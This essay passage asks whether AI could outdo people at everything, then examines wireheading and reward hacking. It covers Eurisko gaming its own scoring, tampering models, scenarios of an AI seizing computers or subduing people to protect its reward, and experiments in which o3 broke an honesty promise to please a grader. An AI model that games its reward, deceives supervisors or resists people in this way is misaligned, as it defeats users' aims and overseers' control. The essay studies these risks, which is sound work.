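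They expect people to contribute by telling AI systems what to do and by overseeing them. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much of the effort goes into specifying exactly what is wanted. They are less hopeful about having a person approve every decision an AI makes. They think that in most cases that person would either approve decisions without really checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe system. Specifying the task is a more durable role, because no AI can serve a client without some indication of what the client wants. But a client can ask an architect for three bedrooms without being good at architecture. Similarly, people could keep the authority to set goals while being much worse than AI at achieving them.

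Oversight may not remain a human speciality either. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) writes that they have heard no explanation of why an AI could not do any particular thing a person can, including managing other AIs. The blogger proposes paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then adding the recordings to the AI's training. This could plausibly let the AI match those people, but surpassing them would take something more, such as practice with feedback on the results.

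The forecasting prediction mostly avoids the problem of a moving standard because it gives the human team only "simple" tools. A team with a spreadsheet and an average of the polls sets a fixed standard for an AI to beat. However, Narayanan and Kapoor say in their later reply that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison. If the human team can consult the best AI forecaster, no AI is likely to outperform it by much, so the prediction could hardly fail and would no longer be a real test.

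Narayanan still holds the broader view. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he describes AI as a technology that will greatly amplify people's potential, and he ends with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". He says the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, makes the future very different from the past.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

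The physicist David Deutsch has a separate argument against minds of a higher kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation. He compares this with number systems. Tally marks become unmanageable as numbers grow, and Roman numerals eventually need new symbols. Ten digits and a rule about their position can represent every whole number, so no other system can represent more of them. General-purpose computers are universal in a similar way, because any of them can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory.

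People understand things that chimpanzees never could, but Deutsch argues that no other mind could surpass people in the same way. A machine could think faster than a person and remember more, but people can make up that difference with computers, much as they already extend their memories with pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help people understand something, then part of the world would be inexplicable to them in principle, and Deutsch thinks that believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural.

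Universality is very different from the claim that people perform near the optimum. It concerns what people could eventually understand, while the optimum concerns how well anyone can do with the information and resources available. A person can understand the rules of chess completely and still lose every game. Deutsch thinks that knowledge can grow without end and that people will always be near the beginning, which is the view his book's title refers to. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim does not depend on universality, because a team could be as good as possible at forecasting elections even if it could never understand some parts of physics.

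One weakness in Deutsch's argument is that a system can be universal in one domain and limited in another. Ten digits can represent every whole number, but they cannot represent one half without further notation. People might likewise be able to explain every kind of thing they can conceive of and not notice what they had missed. A defender of Deutsch can answer that people invented fractions when they needed them and could extend their other ideas in the same way. That claim is hard to test, because people would struggle to recognise an example of something they could not understand.

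The practical objection is that a large enough difference in speed can put a task out of reach even if it is possible in principle. A machine that performs 10^15 steps a second finishes a calculation of 10^18 steps in about 17 minutes. A person with a pencil who performs one step a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

Deutsch answers that the person can use the machine. She would then have the result in 17 minutes, but she would not necessarily understand it. If the machine's explanation ran to ten billion words, she would need about 230 years to read it at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. A team could divide the reading, but then no member would have read the whole explanation. A much shorter explanation may exist, and scientists often find one, but universality does not guarantee one short enough to read in a human lifetime.

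Many tasks also have deadlines. A negotiator who needs a year to see why an offer was bad may eventually understand it as well as a machine that identified the problem immediately, but by then she has signed the contract. Even if Deutsch is right that people can understand everything, a machine could still be better at any task with a deadline.

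## The view that "better at everything" has no clear meaning

Deutsch denies that any mind could be superior to the human mind. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, instead argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions.

Kelly thinks minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order, for example. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is worse than people at most other things. Calculators and search engines are just as uneven. Kelly thinks people picture intelligence as a line, like loudness in decibels, running from a small animal to a genius, which makes it easy to imagine something further along than the genius. He expects engineers to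 build many new kinds of mind that differ from the human mind without ranking above it, and he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

If "better" had no meaning, that prediction would have none either. Kelly evidently accepts comparisons on individual tasks, since he says that squirrels are better than people at remembering acorns. He rejects combining those comparisons into a single verdict.

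In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander defends saying that one mind is more intelligent than another. He compares intelligence to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, because he would beat her at lifting, boxing and gripping. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if Tyson boxes better and Schwarzenegger lifts more. "Intelligence" and "strength" are useful words because the abilities each one covers tend to go together. Scores on the verbal and math parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strengths of a person's two hands.

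This supports the idea that "smarter" means something, but not that a smarter AI would be better at everything. Even with a correlation of 0.72, some brilliant writers could be unable to do arithmetic. Alexander himself says that AI may not surpass people in every way, since people do not surpass even chimpanzees in every way.

### Human ability as one specialism among many

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

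*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut the optic nerve and fitted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that even someone who had the device from infancy would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual cortex depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A simple learning program that treats its inputs as an unordered list would do equally well with either wiring.

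Yampolskiy adds that people divide tasks into easy ones, such as walking, and hard ones, such as playing the violin, and overlook those that no person can learn. Software can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, or tell from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. Intelligence tests do not reveal these gaps in human ability, because their designers include only tasks that people can do.

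Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that brains are general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, answers that people have limited time and memory and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis's claim assumes enough time and memory, while the paper's is about the limited amounts people have.

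Neither answer decides whether AI could be better than people at everything people do. A general AI has to cover human tasks, not every possible task. The specialisation argument even supports the view that there is room to outperform people, because evolution shaped the brain for other purposes and it is unlikely to be near the optimum at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues propose that the field aim for an AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, so they too find the task-by-task comparison meaningful. They object to expecting one system to master everything at once.

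### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Part of their support for that objection is a theorem about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that look for the best point in a finite set and learn the cost of one point at a time. A problem f assigns a cost to every point. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible problems f

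Here m is the number of different points the algorithm has examined, d is the list of costs it found there, and P is the probability of finding that list. The equation means that all algorithms, including random search, do equally well on average. An algorithm that beats another on some problems must lose to it on the rest.

A game with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A player opens the first box and finds a coin. Four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each hold a coin in two of them. The first box therefore gives no information about the others, so no rule for choosing the next box can beat any other.

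Now suppose that the first two boxes always match, either both holding a coin or both empty, and the third is always the opposite. Then only two of the eight arrangements can occur. A player who knows this pattern opens the first box, then the second if the first had a coin or the third if it was empty, and this next pick always has a coin. The player would do badly in arrangements that break the pattern, but those never occur.

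The theorem gives all eight arrangements equal weight, but the problems people actually face are not spread evenly over all the possible ones, as Wolpert and Macready accept. They warn that an algorithm benefits from a pattern in the problems only if it matches that pattern. An AI could therefore beat people on every problem that either ever faces and do worse only on problems that never arise. The theorem also compares algorithms after the same number of steps, regardless of how long the steps take, so it does not rule out a machine that does better by examining a million points in the time a person examines one.

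Experiments can test how much pattern real problems share. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from the fact that random data hardly compress. At most one in 512 strings of bits has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself, whereas real data sets compress a great deal. The researchers also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks learned rules that provably held for new cases, although the tables had no spatial layout for them to use.

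People chose which data to collect, so the data may be more orderly than the universe as a whole. That matters little here because the claim is about tasks people care about.

The theorem also covers an AI that can choose among many algorithms, because a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm. Yampolskiy suggests that such an AI is exempt, which is a mistake. Choosing is worthwhile, again, because real problems have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues found that a program can try many learning methods, keep whichever does best on data it set aside for testing, and lose very little by having considered so many.

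### A single score for intelligence

A fair way to combine results from every possible task would give "smarter" an exact meaning. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) proposes one, a score called Υ, which the ideal agent AIXI maximises. Υ adds up the rewards an agent can expect in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. The agent can be any rule for choosing the next action, whether a program or a person pressing buttons, and the total reward in any environment is at most 1.

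An environment's weight in the score halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it earns high rewards in chess and almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that repeats whatever earned a reward last time scores higher, because repeating it helps a little in a great many environments.

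The weights give simple worlds more importance than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reply that they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler worlds are more likely to be real.

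A worse problem is that the formula relies on program length, which depends on the computer that runs the program, or in practice on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of computer can overturn the whole ranking. With a suitably chosen computer, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but attempts to define a natural one have failed. Kelly is therefore right that nobody has found a neutral scale for ranking all minds.

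### Comparing systems task by task

The claim that AI could be better at everything does not need such a scale. The scores below are invented, and each row has its own unit.

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (rating, higher is better) | 2,850 | 3,500 | 3,600 |
| Translation (errors per 1,000 words, lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Diagnosis (correct cases in 100, higher is better) | 92 | 95 | 97 |
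| Finding a software fault (minutes, lower is better) | 40 | 25 | 20 |

System A is better than the best human in every row, so it is better overall however the rows are weighted. Nobody has to decide how many points of chess rating are worth one translation error. System B is better than the best human in three rows but worse in translation. Whether it is better overall than the best human, or than System A, depends on how much translation matters, which the table doesn't show.

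In decision theory, System A's position is called dominance. Dominitz and Manski explain that one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. We can reject a dominated option without any weighting, but we need weights to choose among the options that remain. The tic-tac-toe example limits the argument to a weaker claim, that AI could be at least as good as people at everything and better wherever people leave room for improvement. Dominance fits this claim too, and requires only that we agree, within each task, on which results are better.

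No agent can be better at everything if "everything" is taken literally. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Their proof uses the fact that if two agents ever act differently, some environment is rigged to reward the first agent's action forever and give the second agent nothing, however clever it is. "Better at everything" therefore makes sense only for a limited list of tasks, and the natural list is the things people do.

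### Humour, art and disagreement between judges

People have no agreed way to rank the results of some human activities. One reader of Astral Codex Ten asked whether a sense of humour could be superhuman. Another doubted it, arguing that humour cannot rise above the level of its audience. A joke that requires knowledge of Classical Chinese, aerodynamics and American football statistics would please almost nobody. A third reader proposed that superhuman humour could mean telling jokes that everyone in the audience understands and enjoys.

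The third reader answers by naming the audience. No single ranking of who is funnier holds for all listeners, but anybody could measure who makes a particular group of forty people laugh more. An AI might do well on this measure, since it could write a different joke for each listener, while a comedian on stage has to tell everyone the same one. It might also lose to an old friend who shares thirty years of memories with the listener. The friend has information the AI lacks, so a fair comparison would have to state what each of them knows.

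Even when the audience is specified, its members' preferences may not produce an overall ranking. Suppose three judges rank three paintings, X, Y and Z. Ana ranks them X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Chloe ranks them Z, X, Y. Each judge is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If an AI painted one of these pictures and people painted the others, the question of which artist was better would have no answer until someone chose a rule for combining the judges' rankings.

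An AI could still win outright if every judge preferred its painting. This is the same idea as dominance across tasks, applied to judges. Where judges disagree deeply, it may be impossible for anyone to win this way, and we should conclude that neither side is better. Such disagreement removes some tasks from the comparison but doesn't make the others less clear.

### Tasks that require a human

In other tasks, people agree about what a good result is, but part of that result is that a human did the task. A panel of computers would not satisfy a defendant's right to a jury of fellow citizens, even if it weighed the evidence perfectly. A survivor's testimony matters because she was there. An AI could write a more moving account, but it would not be her testimony. A machine might feed, comfort and teach a child better than the child's father does, but it would still not be the father. These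 tasks resemble Leike and Hutter's rigged environments, since they reward one kind of agent for what it is.

The large surveys of AI researchers deal with the problem in different ways. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept this definition and told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching this point by 2047.

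*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, used a less demanding standard. Machines had to be better than the median person paid to do the task at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The survey told respondents to ignore whole tasks that law or culture restricts to humans, again with jury service as the example. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked only about a machine that could do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human.

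Ignoring whole tasks excludes more than ignoring aspects of them. Under the 2023 wording, a juror's ability to spot a lying witness still counts, and only the right to sit on the jury is excluded. The 2019 wording excludes the whole job. It also makes the list of tasks depend on current law. If a country allowed only humans to prescribe medicine, prescribing would be excluded until the law changed.

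It is fair to exclude a task from the comparison only if a machine could not do it even in principle, as with the survivor's testimony, and the exclusion should cover only the part of the task for which that is true. A looser rule could ensure that machines never count as better than people. For example, many patients would rather hear bad news from a human doctor, and one could argue from this that being human is part of medicine. But that preference can weaken as people get used to machines, and it does not affect whether the diagnosis is correct.

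Müller and Bostrom's definition describes one machine that can do the work of most professions, but the later definitions do not require a single machine. In the 2019 survey's definition, machines must be able to do the tasks "collectively", and in the 2017 survey's, someone could build machines to do the work of any occupation. Researchers who forecast that AI will do "every task" better may have in mind a large collection of separate systems.

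### Trade-offs within one system

Kelly still objects to putting all these abilities into one system. He writes that engineers can never optimise every dimension at once, and that a Swiss-army-knife mind would do many things passably but none very well. As evidence, he points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person can do.

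The clearest example of such a trade-off is between speed and accuracy. Suppose that a program handling emergency calls gives the right advice 90% of the time if it answers in five seconds, and 99% of the time if it takes ten minutes. Neither setting is better in general, because a caller whose child is choking needs the fast one, while a caller with a rash can wait for more reliable advice. A program that has both settings and can distinguish these calls can use the right setting for each. Kelly's comparison with physical machines is weaker than it seems, because a crane cannot turn into a sewing machine, but software can change settings almost instantly.

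Switching does not help with a call that needs a fast and accurate answer. The program still has to give up some accuracy for speed, but so does a human operator. To be better than the operator, the program only has to be more accurate at every response time from five seconds to ten minutes.

Goldfeder and colleagues describe another trade-off, negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. They conclude that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to separate AIs. Some models reduce the problem by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as support for specialisation, although the user still deals with a single system. Their conclusion also compares AIs with each other rather than with people. A specialist may always fold proteins better than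 a generalist of the same size, but the generalist can still be better than people at both tasks.

Switching modes fails when the ability to switch is the problem. A negotiator known to be unable to bluff can make promises that others believe at once. A system with a bluffing mode cannot get the same trust by turning that mode off, because the other side cannot see which mode is running. Its owners could build a separate system without the mode and let outsiders inspect it, but they would then need two systems to do both jobs.

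## The objection that an AI would also be better at wireheading

Comparing AI with people task by task requires a list of what people do, including many things that hold them back. People put off work, believe flattering stories about themselves and take drugs that feel better than anything they could achieve sober. An AI that was better than people at everything might therefore also be better at harming itself. The usual example is wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward instead of earning it.

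### Electrodes, drugs and Eurisko

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They ran a wire into the reward area of a rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that sent a small shock through the wire. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the rat pressed the lever without resting and would even cross an electrified grid to reach it. It lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early.

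Surgeons have also put electrodes into people's brains, for treatment or research. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex in 2015 that people with an electrode in certain regions press the stimulation button thousands of times an hour and fight to keep it. Cocaine and similar drugs produce the same kind of stimulation chemically. Yampolskiy considers cheating at school loosely related to wireheading, because a student who hacks the school's computer gets the grade without learning the material.

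His two historical examples from machines both involve Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it doing nothing in the morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by stopping. On another occasion, a rule appeared that only found highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers. It earned a very high rating without contributing anything. Lenat fixed this by separating the scoring code from the code that Eurisko could change. Eurisko was far less capable than a person, so wireheading takes little ability when the reward is easy to tamper with.

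Wireheading is an extreme form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL*, a blog post about the habits that training produces, gives the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. A wireheading assistant would set its own reward as high as it could and ignore the user's health. An assistant that hacked its reward without wireheading might improve the real measurements in a way nobody wanted, by threatening the user into exercising all day. The designers intended an assistant that would suggest exercise and encourage the user.

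### The objection as a contradiction

A reconstruction of the objection has four steps:

1. People can wirehead, deceive themselves and procrastinate.
2. An AI that was better than people at everything they do would be better at these things too.
3. The better a system is at these things, the less it achieves.
4. An AI that was better at everything would therefore achieve less than people do, so it would not be better at everything.

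Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to give up the claim that an AI could be better at everything, or at least narrow it to abilities worth having. Narrowing it loses little, because the surveys of AI researchers asked about occupations and economically useful tasks, and procrastination is neither. Being "better" at procrastinating may not mean anything, since people have no agreed way to rank the results.

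But without a rule for deciding which abilities are "worth having", a defender of AI could exclude whatever AI turned out to do badly. The restriction also goes too far if it excludes every harmful ability. Fraud and blackmail are real skills, and an AI better than people at everything would be better at them. A narrower rule would exclude an activity only if doing it means failing at one's own aims. This would exclude procrastination, because a man who puts off his tax return until he has to pay a fine has defeated himself, but it would not exclude fraud, because a con artist who empties someone's bank account has done what he set out to do.

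The rule removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that a capable AI would avoid defeating itself. Someone could accept the rule and still predict that every sufficiently capable system will end up wireheading, as Olds and Milner's rats did.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made this prediction in a tongue-in-cheek tweet and called it the Lebowski theorem, after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort. He wrote that no superintelligent AI is going to "bother with a task that is harder than ...". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as an answer to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would foresee how much work this would take and change itself so that it no longer cared about paperclips.

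The same page quotes an older version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971). In the novel, a dull machine does whatever people tell it to, but a clever one first considers whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Some of the machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace.

Whether Bach's prediction holds depends on what the agent values. Suppose an agent can either do a job or tamper with the gauge that scores the job. Doing the job gives a real result of 10 and a gauge reading of 10. If tampering succeeds, the real result is 0 and the gauge reads 100. If tampering fails, both are 0. If the probability of success is p, the expected reading from tampering is 100p, so an agent that wants the highest reading will tamper when p is above 10%.

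| Chance that tampering succeeds | Reading from doing the job | Expected reading from tampering | Agent that maximises the reading | Agent that values the real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | Works | Works |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | Tampers | Works |

The reading-maximiser has the same goal in both rows, and only its skill at tampering has improved. For the agent that values the real result, not tampering is worth 10 and tampering is worth 0 in both rows, so it never tampers, however skilled it becomes.

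Even for an agent that cares only about the reading, greater ability does not always lead to tampering. If the agent also became good enough at the job to score 60 honestly, a 50% chance of 100 would no longer be worth taking. Punishment has a similar effect. Suppose that people notice a failed attempt and take away the agent's next ten jobs, worth 10 each. Tampering is then worth

100p − 100(1 − p)

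and it beats doing the job only if p is above 55%. Heavier penalties would raise this threshold further, but never to 100%, so an agent that was certain to succeed would still tamper.

An agent might also care about both the reading and the real result, giving weight a to the reading and 1 − a to the result. Doing the job is worth 10 to this agent whatever a is, because the reading and the result are both 10. Tampering is worth 100ap. If tampering is certain to succeed, the agent tampers whenever a is above 10%, so even an agent that mostly wants to do good work could tamper.

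Bach's wording also assumes that the AI would prefer easy tasks to hard ones. People usually do because effort tires them, but a machine would only if its goals penalized effort.

At a 5% chance of success, the two agents in the table behave identically. Alexander makes the same point about real systems in Slate Star Codex, arguing that the main defence against wireheading so far has been a lack of ability. Most programs cannot find their own reward function, and people cannot easily reach the reward centres in their brains. He compares the problem with heroin, which mammals never evolved a defence against because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it. An AI that learns from rewards could likewise work well at the level of a dog and at the level of a person, then fail once it was more capable than people.

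An AI that fails in this way might still be active. Alexander imagines a system built to cure cancer that changes its count of cured cancers to the largest number its memory can hold, then takes over the world's computers to get enough memory to store a larger one. Yampolskiy lists a related scenario in which a machine subdues or kills people so that nobody can reduce its reward. An agent that cares only about its next reward may stop after tampering once, but one that cares about its reward for years to come has to keep the power on and keep people away from whatever measures the reward. That would require skill in engineering, security and persuasion, and the AI could be better than people at all three while being useless to them.

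Developers would also have no reason to keep a system that only set its own score to the maximum, so they would change the design and try again. Yampolskiy expects competition between machines to have a similar effect, because those that wirehead will stagnate while the others improve. He doubts this would restrain a superintelligence, which might have no competitors.

### More skilful, more prone or more resistant

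"Better at wireheading" could mean more skilled at it or more prone to it. An anaesthetist, for example, knows better than most addicts how to produce a blissful state and has the drugs within reach, but in most cases she is much less prone to do it. The phrase could also mean better at resisting the temptation, in the way that someone who is good with money can leave it in the bank.

The objection confuses being more skilful at wireheading with being more prone to it. An AI that was better than people at everything would be more skilful at wireheading, but that skill alone would not make it achieve less. Being more prone to wirehead would, but that doesn't follow from being better at everything. Resisting temptation is also something people do, so the AI would be better at that too, which suggests that it would wirehead less.

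Self-deception raises the same difficulty. It takes skill at inventing comfortable explanations, but also a failure to see through them. If an AI became better at both inventing such explanations and seeing through them, nobody could predict whether it would fool itself more often than people do.

Still, an AI that is able to wirehead may before long do it. In the tampering example, the reading-maximiser tampered once it was skilled enough, although what it wanted hadn't changed. So the reply that ability differs from disposition is reassuring only if the AI values real results.

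### Whether a capable agent would refuse

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in 2011 with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent alter what it observes. Yampolskiy reports their finding that a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries to collect as much reward as it can, would use the box because its reward is part of what it observes. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for how tidy the room looks through its camera can get the maximum reward by taping a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. This would not help a robot whose goal is for the room itself to be tidy and who understands what the photograph does.

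In another paper from the same year, Orseau and Ring found that agents seeking a goal or seeking knowledge would change their own code under pressure from their surroundings, while an agent that sought only to preserve its original code would not. The difference comes from what the agents pursue rather than how skilled they are.

Several researchers have argued that an agent able to predict the consequences of changing itself would choose not to wirehead. Stephen Omohundro's example is a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible. It keeps a count of its wins in memory and could increase the number without winning any games. But if its model of the world correctly represents what winning a game is, it will predict that a version of itself that spends its time increasing the number will win fewer games, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares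 the choice to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, so he refuses the pill, even though he would be glad afterwards that he had taken it.

Daniel Dewey extends the argument to tampering with sensors. An agent that interferes with its own camera has a record of doing so, and if its goal is well designed, it would treat that camera's later pictures as unreliable. Bill Hibbard likewise proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the outside world, though he admits that no simple formula then expresses what the agent is trying to achieve. All of these arguments explain why an agent would keep a goal about the world once it has one, but not how designers could give it such a goal.

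Yampolskiy doubts that even a highly capable agent would be safe. Suppose it could predict the effects of changing its own reward function with 99% accuracy, which he considers superhuman. It would still be wrong about one change in every 100, and he thinks that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go wrong as soon as somebody turned it on. If the errors are independent, its chance of getting n decisions right in a row is

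0.99ⁿ

which is about 37% for 100 decisions and less than 1% for 500.

This calculation exaggerates the danger for most machines. Few of their decisions would be about changing their own goals, and a cautious machine could refuse every such change without analysing it. The calculation matters more for a machine that improves itself by rewriting its own code, since it cannot refuse every rewrite. To have a 99% chance of making a million rewrites without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one in 100 million. Some mistakes would be harmless, and the machine might correct others, but even superhuman accuracy on each decision could be far too low for a long series of them.

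Yampolskiy also suggests that a machine that fully understood its own design might decide that its overall purpose was to fulfil goals in general, and could then exchange its goal for an easier one. This is less convincing, because understanding why one has a goal need not make one want to replace it, just as a mother who learns why evolution made her love her children does not start looking for something easier to love.

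Yampolskiy also asks why some people wirehead if intelligent agents are supposed to avoid it. He answers that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so those without a strong purpose have little to lose. He cites a study that found that more intelligent people are more likely to experiment with drugs. This is only weak evidence that ability makes people more prone to wirehead, because trying a drug is very different from giving up everything else for it. He thinks that people with a cause they would never abandon, such as Gandhi, are the least likely to wirehead, though his evidence is mostly anecdotal. If he is right, a very capable agent could be either highly resistant or highly vulnerable to wireheading, depending on how committed it was to its goals.

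### One improved part

An agent may wirehead even if its goals concern the outside world. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI with separate parts that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict the plans' outcomes, rate those outcomes, and choose the plan with the highest rating. An improvement could be confined to one part, although people usually imagine that a superintelligent version would be better at all of these tasks.

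If the part of the AI that chooses plans became extremely good at predicting the ratings, it might start choosing plans that would cause the AI to give inflated ratings later, or that would rewire the part that does the rating. It would then have a reason to protect the rating part so that the high ratings continued. The AI as a whole would be wireheading, even though its designers had given it a goal about the world and nobody had changed that goal.

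Armstrong also describes a less dramatic failure. With far more computing power, the AI's predictive component might apply its rough model of a human being to everything and predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions.

A commenter objected that the choosing part would not take future ratings into account if its designers had trained it only to make the current decision well. The commenter added that a system that breaks because someone replaced one of its parts has an ordinary engineering problem, not wireheading. The first point is sound for a part that learns from one decision at a time, but weaker for a system that learns from long tasks, in which an early action affects later scores. Armstrong's example also shows that an AI could get better at one of the things people do and become worse overall, so improving every ability separately would not guarantee a better system.

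### What training does to language models

Researchers can now test some of these ideas on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the experiments measure reward hacking, or a tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards. These experiments don't involve wireheading in the strict sense, because the models don't alter the reward itself.

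Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as in the tampering example, a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to please its users when graders and users want the same thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about which coding styles various people and programs preferred. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wanted double quotation marks and the users wanted single ones, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. If the model was trying to please its grader, the two copies would use opposite styles, each matching what it believed the grader wanted.

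The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might then recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. They also had to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's, because a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may assume that users like them too, and use them to please the users. To check the method, they trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

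Typing one kind of quotation mark takes no more skill than typing the other, so this test separates disposition from skill unusually well. The researchers applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, the results changed comparatively little between earlier and later copies. This counts against the possibility that later copies were just better at remembering any document they had read.

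In a more serious test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty earned a reward, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Training had made its honesty depend far more on what it thought the grader rewarded, but had not made it dishonest in general. Because the same training made o3 more capable, the experiment does not show whether greater ability contributed to the change.

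Højmark and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Changing the original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. Both versions started from the same model, so practice at cheating probably caused the larger shift. These results apply only to the kinds of task tested, mainly coding, where graders are common and easy to notice.

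### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Training can spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. In Soubki, Tan and Cranmer's *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the explanation is an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for natural selection. Let T be the average level of a trait across a model's answers. One step of training changes it by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

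Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait become more likely, and E is an average. The last term covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer itself.

Suppose that half of a model's answers copy a hint from the user. If a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and the probability of the others by 0.8, the covariance between copying and the multiplier is 0.1, and the share of answers that copy the hint rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if the grader never rewards copying itself, as long as answers that copy the hint are correct more often than the others.

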